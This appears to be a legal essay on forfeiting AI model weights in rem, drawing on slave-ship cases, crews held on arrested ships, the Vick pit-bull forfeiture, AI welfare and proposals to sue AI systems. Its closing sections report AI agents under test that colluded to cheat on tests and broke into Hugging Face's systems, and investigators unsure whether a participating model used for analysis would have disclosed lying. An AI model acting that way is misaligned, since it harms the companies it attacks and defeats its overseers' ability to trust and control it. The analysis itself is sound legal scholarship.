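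A judge may also turn away a person who has a lawyer and a strong interest in the property. Section 2466 of title 28 allows this when the person knows of an American warrant for his arrest in a related criminal case and stays away to avoid prosecution. The rule also covers a company whose majority shareholder is such a fugitive. The trial court applied it to Younes Nasri in the encrypted-phone case.

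Former executives of Megaupload, a defunct file-sharing service, challenged the rule in a 2017 petition to the Supreme Court, according to Lexis Legal News (2017). SCOTUSblog (2017) lists one of their questions as whether a foreigner living abroad counts as a fugitive when avoiding prosecution is only one of his reasons for staying there. The Court declined to hear the case. If prosecutors charged the foreign founder of an AI company and then proceeded against the company's weights, the founder might have to choose between surrendering to an American court and giving up the weights.

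### Who could claim the weights

Suppose the government seizes all four of the small company's files. The table shows how the existing tests apply to the people and businesses with something to lose, and to the AI itself.

| Party | Connection to the weights | Would a court probably hear it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained the model and controls the files | Yes |
| Lender | Lent money to the developer | Yes, if the weights are security for the loan |
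| Cloud host | Owns the servers and stores the files | Yes for the servers, only sometimes for the files |
| Business customer | Pays to use the model over the internet | No |
| Owner of a fine-tuned version | Has adjusted the model for its own work | Yes for its own file, no for the original weights |
| User of a companion | Has talked to one long-running instance for years | No |
| The AI | Runs on the weights | No |

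The developer's claim is strong while it holds the files or keeps the weights secret. It could also claim a copy that a thief had left on a rented server. But if the developer had published the weights, it might have no more right to a university's copy than a publisher has to a book it has sold.

Section 983's definition of an owner, which Congress wrote for the innocent-owner defence, is a useful guide for the others. It covers a lender with a recorded security interest but excludes anyone with only a general unsecured claim, such as an investor who lent the company money without security. It also excludes a bailee, who looks after property for someone else, unless he identifies that person and shows a legitimate interest of his own. A cloud host would have to name its customer, and it might struggle to show an interest in the files beyond an unpaid bill.

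The exclusion of business customers is the hardest to accept. A firm that uses the model to answer tenants' legal questions could go bankrupt while the government held the weights. But it would not be a claimant, because it has only a contract with the developer, like a shop whose supplier has lost a warehouse of stock. It could sue the developer for breach of contract, or ask to file a brief as a friend of the court, which would not entitle it to call witnesses or appeal. Even the trading firm, the victim of the false invoice, would not be a claimant. It could ask the Justice Department for a share of the forfeited property, but the department would decide whether to grant one.

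Fine-tuning, which means training a model further for a particular use, can produce a separate file. A hospital that keeps such a file on its own computers could claim it if officers seized it. If the file contained only the adjustments, it would be of little use without the original weights. If the developer stored the adjusted model and only gave the hospital access, the hospital would probably be in the same position as any other customer.

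The companion user may suffer the most personal loss. Suppose a widower has talked every evening for four years to one instance, which draws on a saved memory of their conversations. He might own the copyright in the messages he wrote, and a judge might let him have a copy of them, but he couldn't talk to a transcript. Returning the weights would end his loss, so he satisfies that part of the constitutional test. But he has no legal right in the weights. If officers had taken his dog, he could claim it as its owner, however little anyone else would pay for it.

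Courts have a practical reason to require claimants to have a property right. Bress cites a forfeiture treatise reporting that many claims come from people whose only connection to the case is that they read about it online. A popular model might have millions of users, and any of them could file. Judges could handle that by letting one user represent the rest, as they do in class actions, but Congress would first have to give users an interest in the weights that a representative could assert.

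### Why the weights cannot claim themselves

The AI could not file a claim, because the first line of the statute gives that right to "any person claiming an interest in the seized property." Software is not a person in that sense, and it cannot be punished for perjury if its sworn statement is false.

Changing the definition of a person would not be enough. A claimant asks the court to return property to him, or to pay him for his share. Weights that filed a claim would in effect be arguing that nobody could own them, which is a demand for release from ownership, and a forfeiture court has no procedure for granting it. (Captives held as property have made such arguments in other proceedings, and judges have occasionally appointed guardians to speak for animals.)

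Naming the weights as defendant would not give them standing either. The caption in Porcelli's case lists the cash as an appellant alongside him, and the same lawyers appear for both. But when the trial judge struck Porcelli's claim, she entered a default judgment, even though the cash was a named defendant and the government had held it throughout.

Unlike a bag of cash, an AI could write a brief, but the court would have to decide whose brief it was. The instance that paid the false invoice might deny it in its brief, the other thirty-nine at the trading firm might blame their instructions in theirs, and the pupil's instance would know nothing about the payment. The company could also tell any of them what to write. To hear from the AI, the court would have to choose one instance to speak for the weights, although proceeding against the weights was supposed to make that choice unnecessary.

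## Captives, crews and animals held in proceedings against property

Courts have used in rem procedure to hold people and animals as well as ships and cash. In two nineteenth-century American cases, traders claimed captive Africans as cargo, and the captives stayed in custody while judges decided whether anyone owned them. Dogs were the defendants in a 2007 forfeiture case. Seafarers whom nobody has sued can also spend months or years confined to an arrested or abandoned ship.

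### The *Antelope* and the lottery

In 1819 a privateer, a private warship commissioned to attack enemy shipping, secretly took on a crew in Baltimore and went to rob slave ships off the African coast. The crew took 25 Africans from an American ship and others from several Portuguese ones, and captured a Spanish ship, the *Antelope*, along with the Africans on board. After losing their own ship on the coast of Brazil, some of the crew sailed north in the *Antelope* with all the captives. In June 1820 an American revenue cutter found the *Antelope* off Florida with more than 280 Africans aboard and brought it to Savannah, Georgia.

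Five parties made claims, according to the U.S. Supreme Court. The Spanish and Portuguese vice-consuls each claimed some of the captives as the property of their countries' subjects. John Smith, who had been commanding the *Antelope*, claimed them as prizes of war. The U.S. government argued that they were free, because American citizens had transported them in breach of American law. The captain of the cutter wanted a bounty if the government won. If the consuls won, he wanted salvage, the reward for rescuing property at sea.

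The lower court rejected Smith's claim and held that only the 25 captives from the American ship were free, but nobody had offered evidence of who they were. About a third of the captives had died by then, so the court assumed that each group had lost the same proportion, which reduced the 25 to 16. The court ordered a lottery to choose the 16 and divided everyone else between the Spanish and Portuguese claimants.

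Rothman's (2015) review of Jonathan Bryant's *Dark Places of the Earth* describes how officials gathered more than 200 Africans in Savannah in July 1821 for the draw. John Quincy Adams later called the draw a "gambling of human bones".

The lottery could free the right number of captives but miss most of those the court had meant to free, who came from the American ship. If 200 captives were alive and 16 of them had come from that ship, a random draw of 16 would on average include about 1.3 of them (16 × 16 ÷ 200). The other fourteen or fifteen would go into slavery, and as many captives from the Spanish and Portuguese ships would go free in their place.

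The government appealed, and the case reached the Supreme Court in 1825. Chief Justice Marshall described the United States as the "guardian or next friend" of the Africans, acting on their behalf and claiming no property in them. He accepted that the slave trade was contrary to natural law, but he did not think it broke the law of nations, because so many nations had practised it for so long. A Spanish trader might therefore lawfully own the people he had bought. The justices split equally on whether an American court should hand such people back after a rescue like this one, which left in place the lower court's order in favour of the Spanish claimants.

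The Court reduced the Spanish share. Two Spanish officers had sworn that the *Antelope* held 166 Africans when the privateer captured it, though one of them had lost his papers and was speaking from memory. Smith put the number at 93, and a member of the privateer's crew said ninety-odd. Marshall held that the claimants had to prove their number and had proved only 93. Their share of the deaths since the capture also had to be subtracted from that number.

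The Portuguese vice-consul received none of the people he had claimed. He had claimed at least 130 on behalf of owners he hoped to find, and no owner had appeared in five years. Marshall suspected that the real owner was from another country, had used the Portuguese flag as cover and did not dare to come to court. Anyone the Spanish claimants could not prove was theirs would go to the U.S. government, to be dealt with under the laws against the slave trade.

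After 1825, missing evidence counted against the Spanish claimants instead of the captives. A captive went free unless the claimants could show that he was one of the 93, whereas under the lower court's order he became a slave unless the lottery picked him.

### Thirty-nine people

Francis Scott Key had wanted the Court to go further. In the arguments printed with the U.S. Supreme Court's *The Antelope* (1825), he said that some of the captives were certainly entitled to freedom, and that claimants who could not identify their own should receive nobody. He argued that a lottery could not replace proof when one side was claiming liberty. The Court let the Spanish claim stand but required the claimants to identify individuals. The judges in Georgia still disagreed about whether to do this by lot or by evidence, and the Supreme Court required evidence in a one-paragraph order, *The Antelope*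 (1826).

The lower court calculated that deaths had reduced the Spanish share of the captives from 93 to 50, and it then had to identify those 50. The main evidence came from Grondona, who had been the *Antelope*'s second officer when the Spanish traders loaded their captives. The marshal had taken him to see about fifty of the Africans, who had been working on Savannah's fortifications under William Richardson. They stood in a line while he made signs and spoke to them in a language that the other witnesses did not understand. Most of them seemed to know him.

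By the time of the hearing, Grondona had disappeared and people thought he was dead. The court had the captives parade in front of the courthouse, where Richardson picked out 34 who had worked on the fortifications. The marshal testified that Grondona had recognised five others. In 1827 the U.S. Supreme Court accepted this as proof that 39 people belonged to the Spanish claimants.

This was poor evidence for enslaving anyone. Richardson admitted that he could not say all the labourers had recognised Grondona, and by pointing to 34 people he showed only that they had worked for him. Even so, the demand for proof spared eleven people from slavery. By the Court's arithmetic the claimants were entitled to 50 people, but they received 39 because nobody could identify the other eleven.

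The Court's arithmetic also gives a rough idea of how many others there were. If 93 out of about 280 captives had become 50, then about 150 were still alive, and roughly 110 of them went to the U.S. government. According to the National Archives' *The Antelope*, the government sent the people in its custody back to Africa, and American slave owners bought the rest. (The same summary says that Portuguese claimants shared in the proceeds, which cannot be right if the Supreme Court dismissed their claim.)

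Most of the captives were children when the case began. The marshal received 258 living people in July 1820 and estimated their average age at under fourteen, according to the Amelia Island Museum of History. According to Kentake Page, a Black history website, 116 captives died in Savannah during the case. Rothman writes that the marshal made large profits from the people in his charge. Some of the captives ran away, and others had children of their own before the case ended.

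The marshal also charged sixteen cents a day for each person's upkeep. The judges in Georgia disagreed about whether the government had to pay this before it collected the people in its share. The Supreme Court held that the marshal had no lien on the Africans and must send his bill to the Treasury, whereas the keeper of an arrested ship is paid first from the sale money. The Court observed that the people going to the government were not slaves, prisoners of war or accused criminals, so Georgia's laws set no rate for keeping them. The Spanish claimants had to pay their share of the costs before they could take the 39 people.

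### The *Amistad*

In 1839 slave traders carried more than 500 captives from West Africa to Cuba, in breach of Spanish law. Two planters in Havana, José Ruiz and Pedro Montes, bought 49 men and four children from the Mende region. The planters had official passes that gave the captives Spanish names and described them as long-standing residents of Spanish territory.

*Amistad*, Ragsdale's (2002) history for the Federal Judicial Center, describes a revolt by Mende captives whom planters were shipping along the Cuban coast in the schooner *Amistad*. The captives broke out of their irons, killed the captain and the cook, and ordered the planters to sail for Africa. The planters turned north and west at night, and after two months the ship reached Long Island. Lieutenant Thomas Gedney of the U.S. Navy took the ship and the 42 surviving Mende to Connecticut.

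Gedney wanted salvage, so the case began in admiralty with a libel, the old name for a complaint. Others then made their own claims. (The U.S. Supreme Court lists a few more, from Cuban merchants who owned cargo and from men on Long Island who also wanted salvage.)

| Party | What the party asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gedney and his crew | Salvage on the ship, the cargo and the captives, whom they valued at $25,000 | One-third of the value of the ship and cargo, and nothing for the captives |
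| Ruiz and Montes | The Mende, as their slaves | Refused |
| The U.S. attorney, on behalf of Spain | Return of the ship, cargo and captives under a treaty, or else an order sending the captives to Africa | No return of the Mende, and no order to send them to Africa |
| The dead captain's heirs | Antonio, the captain's slave | Granted |
| The Mende | Release | Granted in 1841 |

The marshal held the Mende under two warrants, one to arrest the adults as murderers and pirates and one to seize all the captives as property. A federal court soon dismissed the criminal charges because the killings had taken place at sea on a foreign ship. The captives' lawyers then sought habeas corpus, an order that makes a jailer justify a detention. Although no criminal charges remained, Justice Smith Thompson refused to release the Mende because the claims to them as property were still undecided.

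A group of abolitionists supplied lawyers for the Mende, who entered the case as respondents. The law report dates this to 19 September 1839 and Ragsdale to the November session. In their answer, the Mende denied that they were property and that the court had any power over them, whereas an ordinary claimant would have claimed property. Judge Andrew Judson let them contest the case on that basis. In an extract printed in the Federal Judicial Center's teaching guide *Amistad*, he wrote that the Africans "come in person, as our law permits them to do".

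Because the Mende captives were allowed to take part in the case, they could give evidence. The planters relied on passes recording that the captives had lived in Spanish territory for years. The captives' lawyers found a translator, and at the trial in January 1840 three of the captives, including their leader, Cinque, testified that they had been brought from Africa only months before. Other witnesses testified that officials in Havana often falsified such passes. President Van Buren had been so confident the captives would lose that he had sent a navy ship to take them to Cuba, but Judge Judson ruled that they were not slaves under Spanish law and ordered the government to send them to Africa.

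Van Buren's government appealed, and Justice Joseph Story gave the Supreme Court's decision in March 1841. The treaty with Spain covered merchandise rescued from pirates, if the owner could prove his title. Story thought the treaty might cover people if Spanish law treated them as lawful slaves, but Spain had banned the African slave trade and declared its victims free. The captives had been kidnapped and were trying to get home, so they were not pirates, and the fraudulent passes did not prove title. Story added in *Opinion of the Supreme Court in United States v. The Amistad (1841)* that if the captives were free, the treaty could not bind them.

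Story also cancelled the order to send them to Africa. American law provided for the removal of people whom traders had brought in as slaves, but the Mende had been in control of the ship when it arrived. They were free, but nobody had a duty to pay their passage. Their supporters charged the public admission to hear them sing and tell their story, and in November 1841 the 35 survivors sailed for Sierra Leone.

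Antonio had not joined in the Mende's answer. Judson ordered him returned to the captain's heirs. Nobody appealed that order, and the ruling that freed the Mende did not change it.

The U.S. government had argued for the captives' freedom in the *Antelope*, but in the *Amistad* it argued for giving the Mende captives to Spain. The Mende did not have to depend on the government because they had their own lawyers, and Story's opinion largely followed the argument those lawyers had made from the start.

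### Crews on arrested and abandoned ships

Arresting a ship can confine its crew without any court deciding anything about them. The crew aren't parties to the case unless they file a claim, usually for unpaid wages. Somebody has to look after an idle ship, and sailors may fear they will never be paid if they leave. An owner who has run out of money may also stop sending food and fuel.

Mohammed Aisha, from Syria, had been chief officer of the cargo ship *Aman* for two months when Egypt detained it over expired safety certificates, according to SWZ Maritime's *Seafarer Mohammad Aisha is going home after four years on abandoned ship* (2021). The problem could have been solved fairly easily, but a contractor had not paid for fuel and the owners in Bahrain were in financial trouble. While the captain was ashore, an Egyptian court made Aisha the ship's "legal guardian". He could not leave until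 somebody bought the ship or took his place. In the BBC's *Stranded sailor allowed to leave abandoned ship after four years*, he says nobody told him what the order meant, and he found out months later, when other crew members began to leave.

Aisha was alone on board for more than 18 months, TradeWinds reported. The ship had no power, so he swam ashore to charge his phone and get food. He went home in April 2021, after nearly four years, when the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) offered a representative to replace him. The ITF was still trying to recover his wages, according to The Maritime Executive's *Chief mate stuck on abandoned freighter for four years goes home*. A Turkish captain, Vehbi Kara, was trapped on another ship in the Suez Canal under the same kind of order. The ITF got him moved to a hotel, but he still could not leave Egypt.

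The court appointed Aisha to protect the ship but gave no one the job of protecting Aisha. Ship arrest can be done differently. An American marshal, for example, can hire a keeper who goes home at the end of each shift. But the American rules on arrest were written to preserve the ship and the creditors' money, and they leave most questions about the crew's welfare to other laws.

The main international law on the subject is the Maritime Labour Convention. Since January 2017, amendments adopted in 2014 have required shipowners to carry insurance or similar security against abandonment. An owner abandons a seafarer if he fails to pay for the seafarer's journey home, leaves him without necessary support, or otherwise cuts ties with him, which includes not paying his wages for at least two months. The security must cover the journey home, up to four months' unpaid wages, and essentials such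 as food, drinking water and medical care.

Insurance helps a sailor with a lien for his wages support himself while he waits for the money. But it covers only four months' wages, which would be about a twelfth of what Aisha earned during his time on the *Aman*. It also pays for a plane ticket, but a sailor can't use one if a court has ordered him to stay on board.

The number of abandoned seafarers rose again in 2025, by about a third, to 6,223 on 410 ships, according to the ITF. They were owed $25.8 million, or roughly $4,100 each. The figures do not show how many of the ships were under arrest. According to India Shipping News' *More than 6,000 seafarers were left stranded in 2025 without pay*, 82% of the ships flew flags of convenience, meaning they were registered in countries with which their owners had little connection. The ITF wants those countries to record who really owns each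 ship before registering it. Arrest was supposed to bring a hidden owner to court, but an owner may prefer to lose an old ship and leave the crew unpaid.

### The pit bulls

In April 2007 a sheriff's department in Virginia seized 53 pit bulls from a property belonging to Michael Vick, a star American football player. The U.S. government's *Verified Complaint in Rem* (2007) alleged that a group called Bad Newz Kennels had trained dogs there and entered them in fights since 2002. The case against the dogs is called *United States v. Approximately 53 Pit Bull Dogs*.

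The case began like a forfeiture of cash. Nobody filed a valid claim, and on 31 August the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia (2007) entered a default judgment that gave the government title to all the dogs. But the judge limited what the government could do with them by keeping them in the custody of the Department of Agriculture until experts had evaluated them and the court had approved a plan.

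A team assembled by the ASPCA, an animal-welfare charity, tested the dogs' behaviour from 4 to 6 September, according to the Guardian/Special Master's *Summary Report*. The team thought 48 of the 49 dogs it evaluated might be suitable for a new home under some conditions. The other dog, number 2621, had a history of biting people, and the U.S. government (2007) recommended putting it down. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia agreed in its *First Order as to Disposition*.

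For the other 48, prosecutors asked the judge to appoint a guardian who would recommend what should happen to each dog and could arrange temporary housing. On 16 October the judge appointed Rebecca Huss, a law professor, as "guardian/special master". (A special master is an outsider who investigates a matter for a court.) In *Lessons Learned*, Huss compares the dogs to human victims of abuse and says they needed someone to represent their interests. Her job was not only to argue for the dogs, because she also had to decide whether each one could live safely around people and other animals.

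The court adopted her report and let the Department of Agriculture place the dogs permanently with the rescue organisations she had recommended. Of the 49 dogs, 47 went to such groups, and one more was put down because of illness.

Huss was appointed because the government asked for it and the judge agreed. By then the government already owned the dogs, so she had no part in deciding who should have them in the first place. The court had also already ordered the death of dog number 2621, and nobody had been appointed to argue that the experts were wrong about that dog.

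A later forfeiture in Illinois, *United States of America v. Approximately 64 Dogs*, looked more like an ordinary property case. The U.S. District Court judge entered default against 14 people and 27 unclaimed dogs, listing the dogs by colour, sex and serial number. A man named McDuffy claimed nine others, but he had not sworn to his claim or sent it to the right government lawyer, so prosecutors asked the court to strike it. One of the nine died at the ASPCA during the case, and the court allowed the charity to put down another, Brownie, because of severe behavioural problems and a declining quality of life.

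The contrast with the Virginia case is only partial, because the Illinois judge did consider Brownie individually. But the judge did so when the charity wanted to euthanize the dog, whereas the Virginia court had every remaining dog assessed before deciding where any of them would go.

### Protections that somebody had to add

Although captives, crews and dogs need different things from a court, the cases show which protections came with in rem proceedings and which someone had to add.

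| Protection | What the in rem procedure supplied | What somebody added |
|---|---|---|
| A chance to be heard | Notice to people with claims to the property | An answer from the Mende denying that they were property |
| A guardian | A custodian for the property | The U.S. government as next friend in the *Antelope*, and Huss for the pit bulls |
| Individual assessment | A description good enough for an officer to seize the property | Proof of each captive's identity, and tests of each dog's behaviour |
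| Care in custody | Money for the property's upkeep | Abandonment insurance for crews, and temporary homes for the dogs |

The most useful protection in the procedure itself was the rule that claimants must prove title. It defeated the Portuguese claim in the *Antelope* and the planters' claim in the *Amistad*. But it protected the captives only because somebody disputed the claimants' evidence and the law treated the captives as free if the claims failed. By contrast, the pit bulls became government property when nobody proved a claim to them.

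A court can seize dogs or drugs without an exact count, and the Georgia court could hold the *Antelope*'s captives before anyone knew which ship each had come from. Their identities mattered once the court had to decide what would happen to each of them.

### If an AI system had welfare

Nobody has established whether any AI system has welfare, meaning that its existence can go well or badly for it. The captives were people whom traders had kidnapped, and borrowing a procedure from their cases does not imply that software is in a similar moral position. A judge who seized an AI system might still want to take precautions in case it has welfare.

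Care in custody would be the easiest of these protections to provide, because a stored copy of an AI doesn't need daily care as a dog does. If an AI could have good or bad experiences only while it was running, storing its weights would not make it suffer, though it might still lose something if nobody ever ran it again. The judge could guard against that loss by ordering the custodian to delete nothing until the case was over. The order should cover the saved contexts of the instances as well as the weights. If experts wanted to run the model to test it, the judge could also ask whether the tests might harm it.

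Assessing the instances individually would be much harder than assessing the pit bulls, because each dog had one body and one history, whereas the small company's 3,000 instances share the same weights. One assessment might be enough if the welfare belonged to the model as a whole, but if each instance had its own, the forty at the trading firm might have forty separate interests. The judge might decide that the firm could safely run ten of them and had to shut down thirty. Choosing the thirty by lot would be harmless if the instances had no interests of their own. If they did, the judge would be repeating the mistake made in Savannah, where the court fixed a number and let chance decide which people suffered for it. The court would then have to decide which instances it was restraining, even if it proceeded against the weights.

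A guardian could represent the model without the court having to choose one instance to speak for it. The pit bulls had a guardian although nobody had decided that a dog was a person. The guardian would have difficulty knowing what to recommend. Experts can learn something about a dog's fear or aggression from its behavior, but an AI system's statements about its own welfare may reflect the text it was trained on. It is also unclear whether a model would be better off running, stored or retrained. The guardian should at least be independent of both the company and the government, since the government took opposite sides in the *Antelope* and the *Amistad*. The judge should also appoint the guardian before ordering any deletion, because the guardian came too late for dog number 2621.

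Party status would carry over least well to AI systems. The Mende were already free under Spanish law and could prove it by taking part in the case, but an AI system has no comparable right to prove. A legislature would first have to create one and decide whether it belonged to the weights or to each instance.

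## Proposals to proceed against AI systems, and a worked case

Several legal scholars have considered how a court might proceed against an AI system as a thing. Most wanted a way to compensate victims when a machine had caused a loss and no human seemed to be at fault. They wrote less about how to stop the machine, and they disagree about what the court should seize.

### A robot, its revenue or its title

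Dana Koerner's proposal is the closest to ship arrest. In the article *Doctor Roboto* (2019), Koerner suggested that a patient might have a lien on the surgical robot that injured him, even if no human was to blame. Loy's *Legal Liability for Artificially Intelligent “Robot Lawyers”* (2022) explains that Koerner relied on *The China*, in which the owners of a sunken brig could collect from a steamship whose owners had done nothing wrong. Koerner accepted that this kind of liability currently exists only in admiralty, so a legislature would have to extend it to hospitals.

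A surgical robot would make a good res because it is one expensive machine, an officer can lock the room it stands in, and the hospital will want it back. But the lien would attach only to that machine. If a software fault caused the injury, the maker's robots in other hospitals would keep operating with the same fault.

Loy applies the idea to programs that do legal work without a lawyer's supervision. His main example, DoNotPay, began as an app for contesting parking tickets and later offered to help users sue in small claims courts. He fears that a user who gets bad advice from such a program will have nobody to sue. The company may never have become the user's lawyer, a court may decide that intangible software is not a product, and the program may not count as the company's agent because the law requires an agent to be a person. Loy would therefore let the user proceed against the program.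 He thinks a program made "only of 1's and 0's" has no inherent value, so he would attach a lien to its profits or revenues instead. His model is domain-name law, but he would let the plaintiff recover damages, which that law does not allow.

Loy probably underestimates what software is worth, since a developer could sell the weights of a good model for a lot of money. A lien on revenue also falls on the company, because users pay the company, not the program. The lien might persuade the company to improve the program. But it is a strange way to restrain a program, because the creditor would have a reason to want the program to keep running, since the revenue ends when it stops.

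Loy also cites an article on copyright, Liebesman and Young's *Litigating Against the Artificially Intelligent Infringer* (2020), in support of in rem jurisdiction over AI, but Liebesman and Young find such suits a poor fit. They were asking whether an AI could be an author, and they reasoned that an author must also be someone others can sue for copying. An in rem case would settle rights in the AI, but a novelist whose book it has copied only wants to protect her book. They also consider quasi in rem jurisdiction, in which a court seizes property to decide a claim against a particular defendant, but object that the novelist could then recover no more than the property was worth.

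They also raise practical difficulties. Cloud companies keep the same program on several servers, so a court may not be able to determine where the AI is, and a foreign country might forbid anyone to serve a lawsuit on an AI there. They conclude that the law should leave authorship to humans and the entities humans control. A copyright owner can already ask for more than money in an ordinary lawsuit against a company. When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, it asked the court to order the destruction of models that incorporated its articles.

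Leibo and colleagues, who suggested "arresting" the software of an agent with no traceable owner, also propose a sanction that would leave the software in place. An AI agent would need a registration certificate to do business, and a court that found against the agent would seize its registered title, meaning its right to operate. This is more like taking away a driver's licence than impounding a car. Other businesses would refuse to deal with the agent, and the companies that run the underlying models could check a list of sanctioned agents before serving an agent. They also suggest requiring agents to have capital or insurance, from which a court could pay victims. The model is the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master let a slave trade with and that limited the master's liability.

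An agent that had lost its title might copy itself and register again. To address this, Leibo and colleagues suggest recording which agent created which, and perhaps putting new agents on probation. One version of their system punishes only the agent that did the harm and lets similar agents continue. The other also imposes weaker sanctions on the agents that supervised it or worked beside it. Both versions still require someone to tell instances apart to find out which agent did the harm.

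The proposal also does not cover model weights. Leibo and colleagues define an agent as a history of interactions together with particular data, tools and the code that connects them. They assume that the companies behind the base models, on which other people build agents, are already accountable, and they point out that these companies are few and easy to identify. That assumption is reasonable in a paper about agents, but it makes the paper weak support for seizing weights. If a model tends to invent invoices no matter who uses it, taking away one agent's title would not remove the cause, and the company that trained the model would have to deal with it.

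### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a company that could be sued, called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. It could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. AIs would run it, but the law would require it to have identifiable human owners. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and nothing would count as its act without that certificate. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AIs, much as a firm lets a junior employee approve small purchases.

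The certificate would link an act to the human owner, which solves the problem of thin identity. Arbel and colleagues rely on incentives to solve thick identity. An AI with long-term goals needs money, and it needs computing power to run at all. A-corps would hold these resources. If a manager shared control with an AI pursuing different goals, the other AI might spend the money, so managers would be careful about which AIs they let in. A-corps with careless managers would tend to go broke. Arbel and colleagues expect each surviving A-corp to eventually behave like a single agent with consistent goals, and to avoid harming people because it would have to pay for the harm. A court could then fine the A-corp without counting the AIs inside it.

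An A-corp would have a name, assets and a right to be heard, whereas a set of weights has at most the assets. But the argument about incentives depends on time and competition. It hardly applies to agents that a developer starts for a test and shuts down a few days later, since they have no money to lose. The certificate is also better suited to contracts than to break-ins, because an AI breaking into a computer is unlikely to present one. The law would need another rule to connect the break-in to an A-corp, such as making each A-corp liable for whatever runs on its computing power.

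### Orders addressed to the developer

If a regulator knows who developed a model, it can order the developer to withdraw or delete the model. The U.S. Federal Trade Commission has done this several times. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app. The Commission alleged that the company had misled users about its use of face recognition and had kept photos after users closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos and swear under penalty of perjury that it had done so.

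The Everalbum case was about how the company got its data, but the Commission's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was partly about how its face-recognition system behaved. The system had wrongly matched customers to people the company suspected of shoplifting, and employees had confronted some of those customers. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same.

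Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. Wilson's *Governing “Things”* (2024) places it in a long history of attempts to govern nonhumans, including a pig that a French court sentenced to hang in 1494 for killing a child. The Commission took from two companies something they had gained by breaking the law or could not use safely. It did not accuse the models of anything, so the comparison with the pig would be fair only for an attempt to punish a model.

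The European Commission has a broader power. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the provider does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the provider what it has found and let it respond. If a model runs only on the provider's servers, the provider could withdraw it within hours, but a recall of published weights would depend on thousands of people who downloaded them deleting their copies.

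These orders work because a court can punish a company that disobeys them. *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) points out that a court can hold a person or company in contempt, but that ordering a robot to stop doing something is much harder. An AI that ignored such an order could not be jailed and would have no money to pay a fine.

Proceeding against the weights therefore adds little when the developer is known, within the court's reach and likely to obey. A judge can order the developer to switch off a model without taking ownership of it. A federal injunction also binds the developer's staff and anyone who knowingly helps it break the order, which would usually cover a cloud host. After the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI said it had slowed some of its research and strengthened its security and monitoring, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police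 AI* (2026). This did not require seizing its weights, although a company can reverse a voluntary slowdown.

The in rem form becomes more useful if the developer is failing. If the developer goes bankrupt and its creditors sell the weights to a company abroad, the buyer could argue that it is not bound by an order telling the old company to keep the model switched off. If the government had already taken title through forfeiture, the creditors would have had nothing to sell. A forfeiture judgment would also settle the claims of lenders and co-owners in one case. However, customers would lose the model and have no right to appear in the case. By contrast, the Federal Trade Commission published the Everalbum settlement for public comment before making it final, so a customer could have objected without owning anything.

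### State laws against AI personhood

Some American states have passed laws against legal personhood for AI. Idaho's 2022 law denies it, and Utah's 2024 law forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise it. Neither law seems to prevent an in rem case against an AI system, because both also deny personhood to inanimate objects, and police in both states still seize cars and cash and forfeit them in civil proceedings.

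The laws do block some of the other proposals. If courts would not accept an in rem case, Loy would have states give robot lawyers limited personhood so that a client could sue them in personam. Leibo and colleagues support requiring certain AIs to register as legal persons. Utah and Idaho would have to change their laws to allow either proposal. They might already allow an A-corp, since the company would be the legal person and the AIs would only run it. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would prevent that too, by barring AI systems from managing companies.

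A judge in one of these states might also hesitate to appoint a guardian for seized weights, because that could look like recognising the weights as a person. The objection seems weak after the pit-bull case, and the judge could avoid it by calling the guardian a special master.

But these laws do not create a right to seize anything. A plaintiff would still need a statute or lien that applied to the weights to proceed against them in Utah.

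### A case on the scale of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, a research nonprofit, and a contractor from another group, Redwood Research. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, each an instance in the terms used here, had worked together to cheat on tests. Of these, 688 took part in the attack, according to Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*, a Greek news report.

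This hypothetical case uses the same numbers but simpler facts. One American developer has trained one model and keeps three stored copies, in data centres in Virginia, Oregon and Ireland. It starts 1,200 instances for a test, and 688 of them break into another company's computers. Meanwhile, customers are running another 60,000 instances from the same weights, none of them involved in the break-in.

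The U.S. government files a forfeiture case against the weights. The caption could read *United States v. Three Stored Copies of Model Weights*, followed by the hash of the files and the addresses of the data centres. It does not have to mention an instance of the model.

The government also needs a legal ground, and it probably has none under current law. The federal hacking and fraud statutes require intent, and nobody at the developer intended the break-in. Prosecutors would have a better argument if a manager had learned about the break-in and let the test continue, because the weights might then be property that a person used for hacking. Suppose, however, that Congress has passed a law that allows forfeiture of weights if instances running on them break into a computer, whether or not any human intended it. The law follows the usual forfeiture procedure.

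Under that law, the government must connect the break-in to these weights, but it doesn't have to decide which of the 688 instances did the most damage. Connecting the break-in to the weights would have been harder in the real incident because, according to Newsbeast, two of OpenAI's models were involved. Prosecutors would have had to sort the agents by the weights they were running on before proceeding against either model.

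A judge then issues a warrant without hearing from the developer. Officers in Virginia and Oregon seize the storage devices and have the servers shut down, which stops every instance there. But the Irish copy can keep running, and the developer could move its customers' work to Dublin. Since the court may have no power over a file in Ireland, the quickest solution is an order in personam requiring the developer to shut down the Irish servers.

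Shutting everything down creates a problem for the investigation. Mother Jones reports that METR's team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to search the records of what the agents did. The team said manual analysis would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. The team noticed no cases of the model lying but was not confident it would have detected them. If the government needed the seized model to examine the evidence against it, the judge would have to let some instances run while the others stayed off. Another company's model would be a better choice if it was good enough for the work.

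The government then gives notice, and the developer, the data centre operators and any secured lender file claims. The customers, the company that suffered the break-in and the instances have no standing. Nobody has to identify an instance at this stage either.

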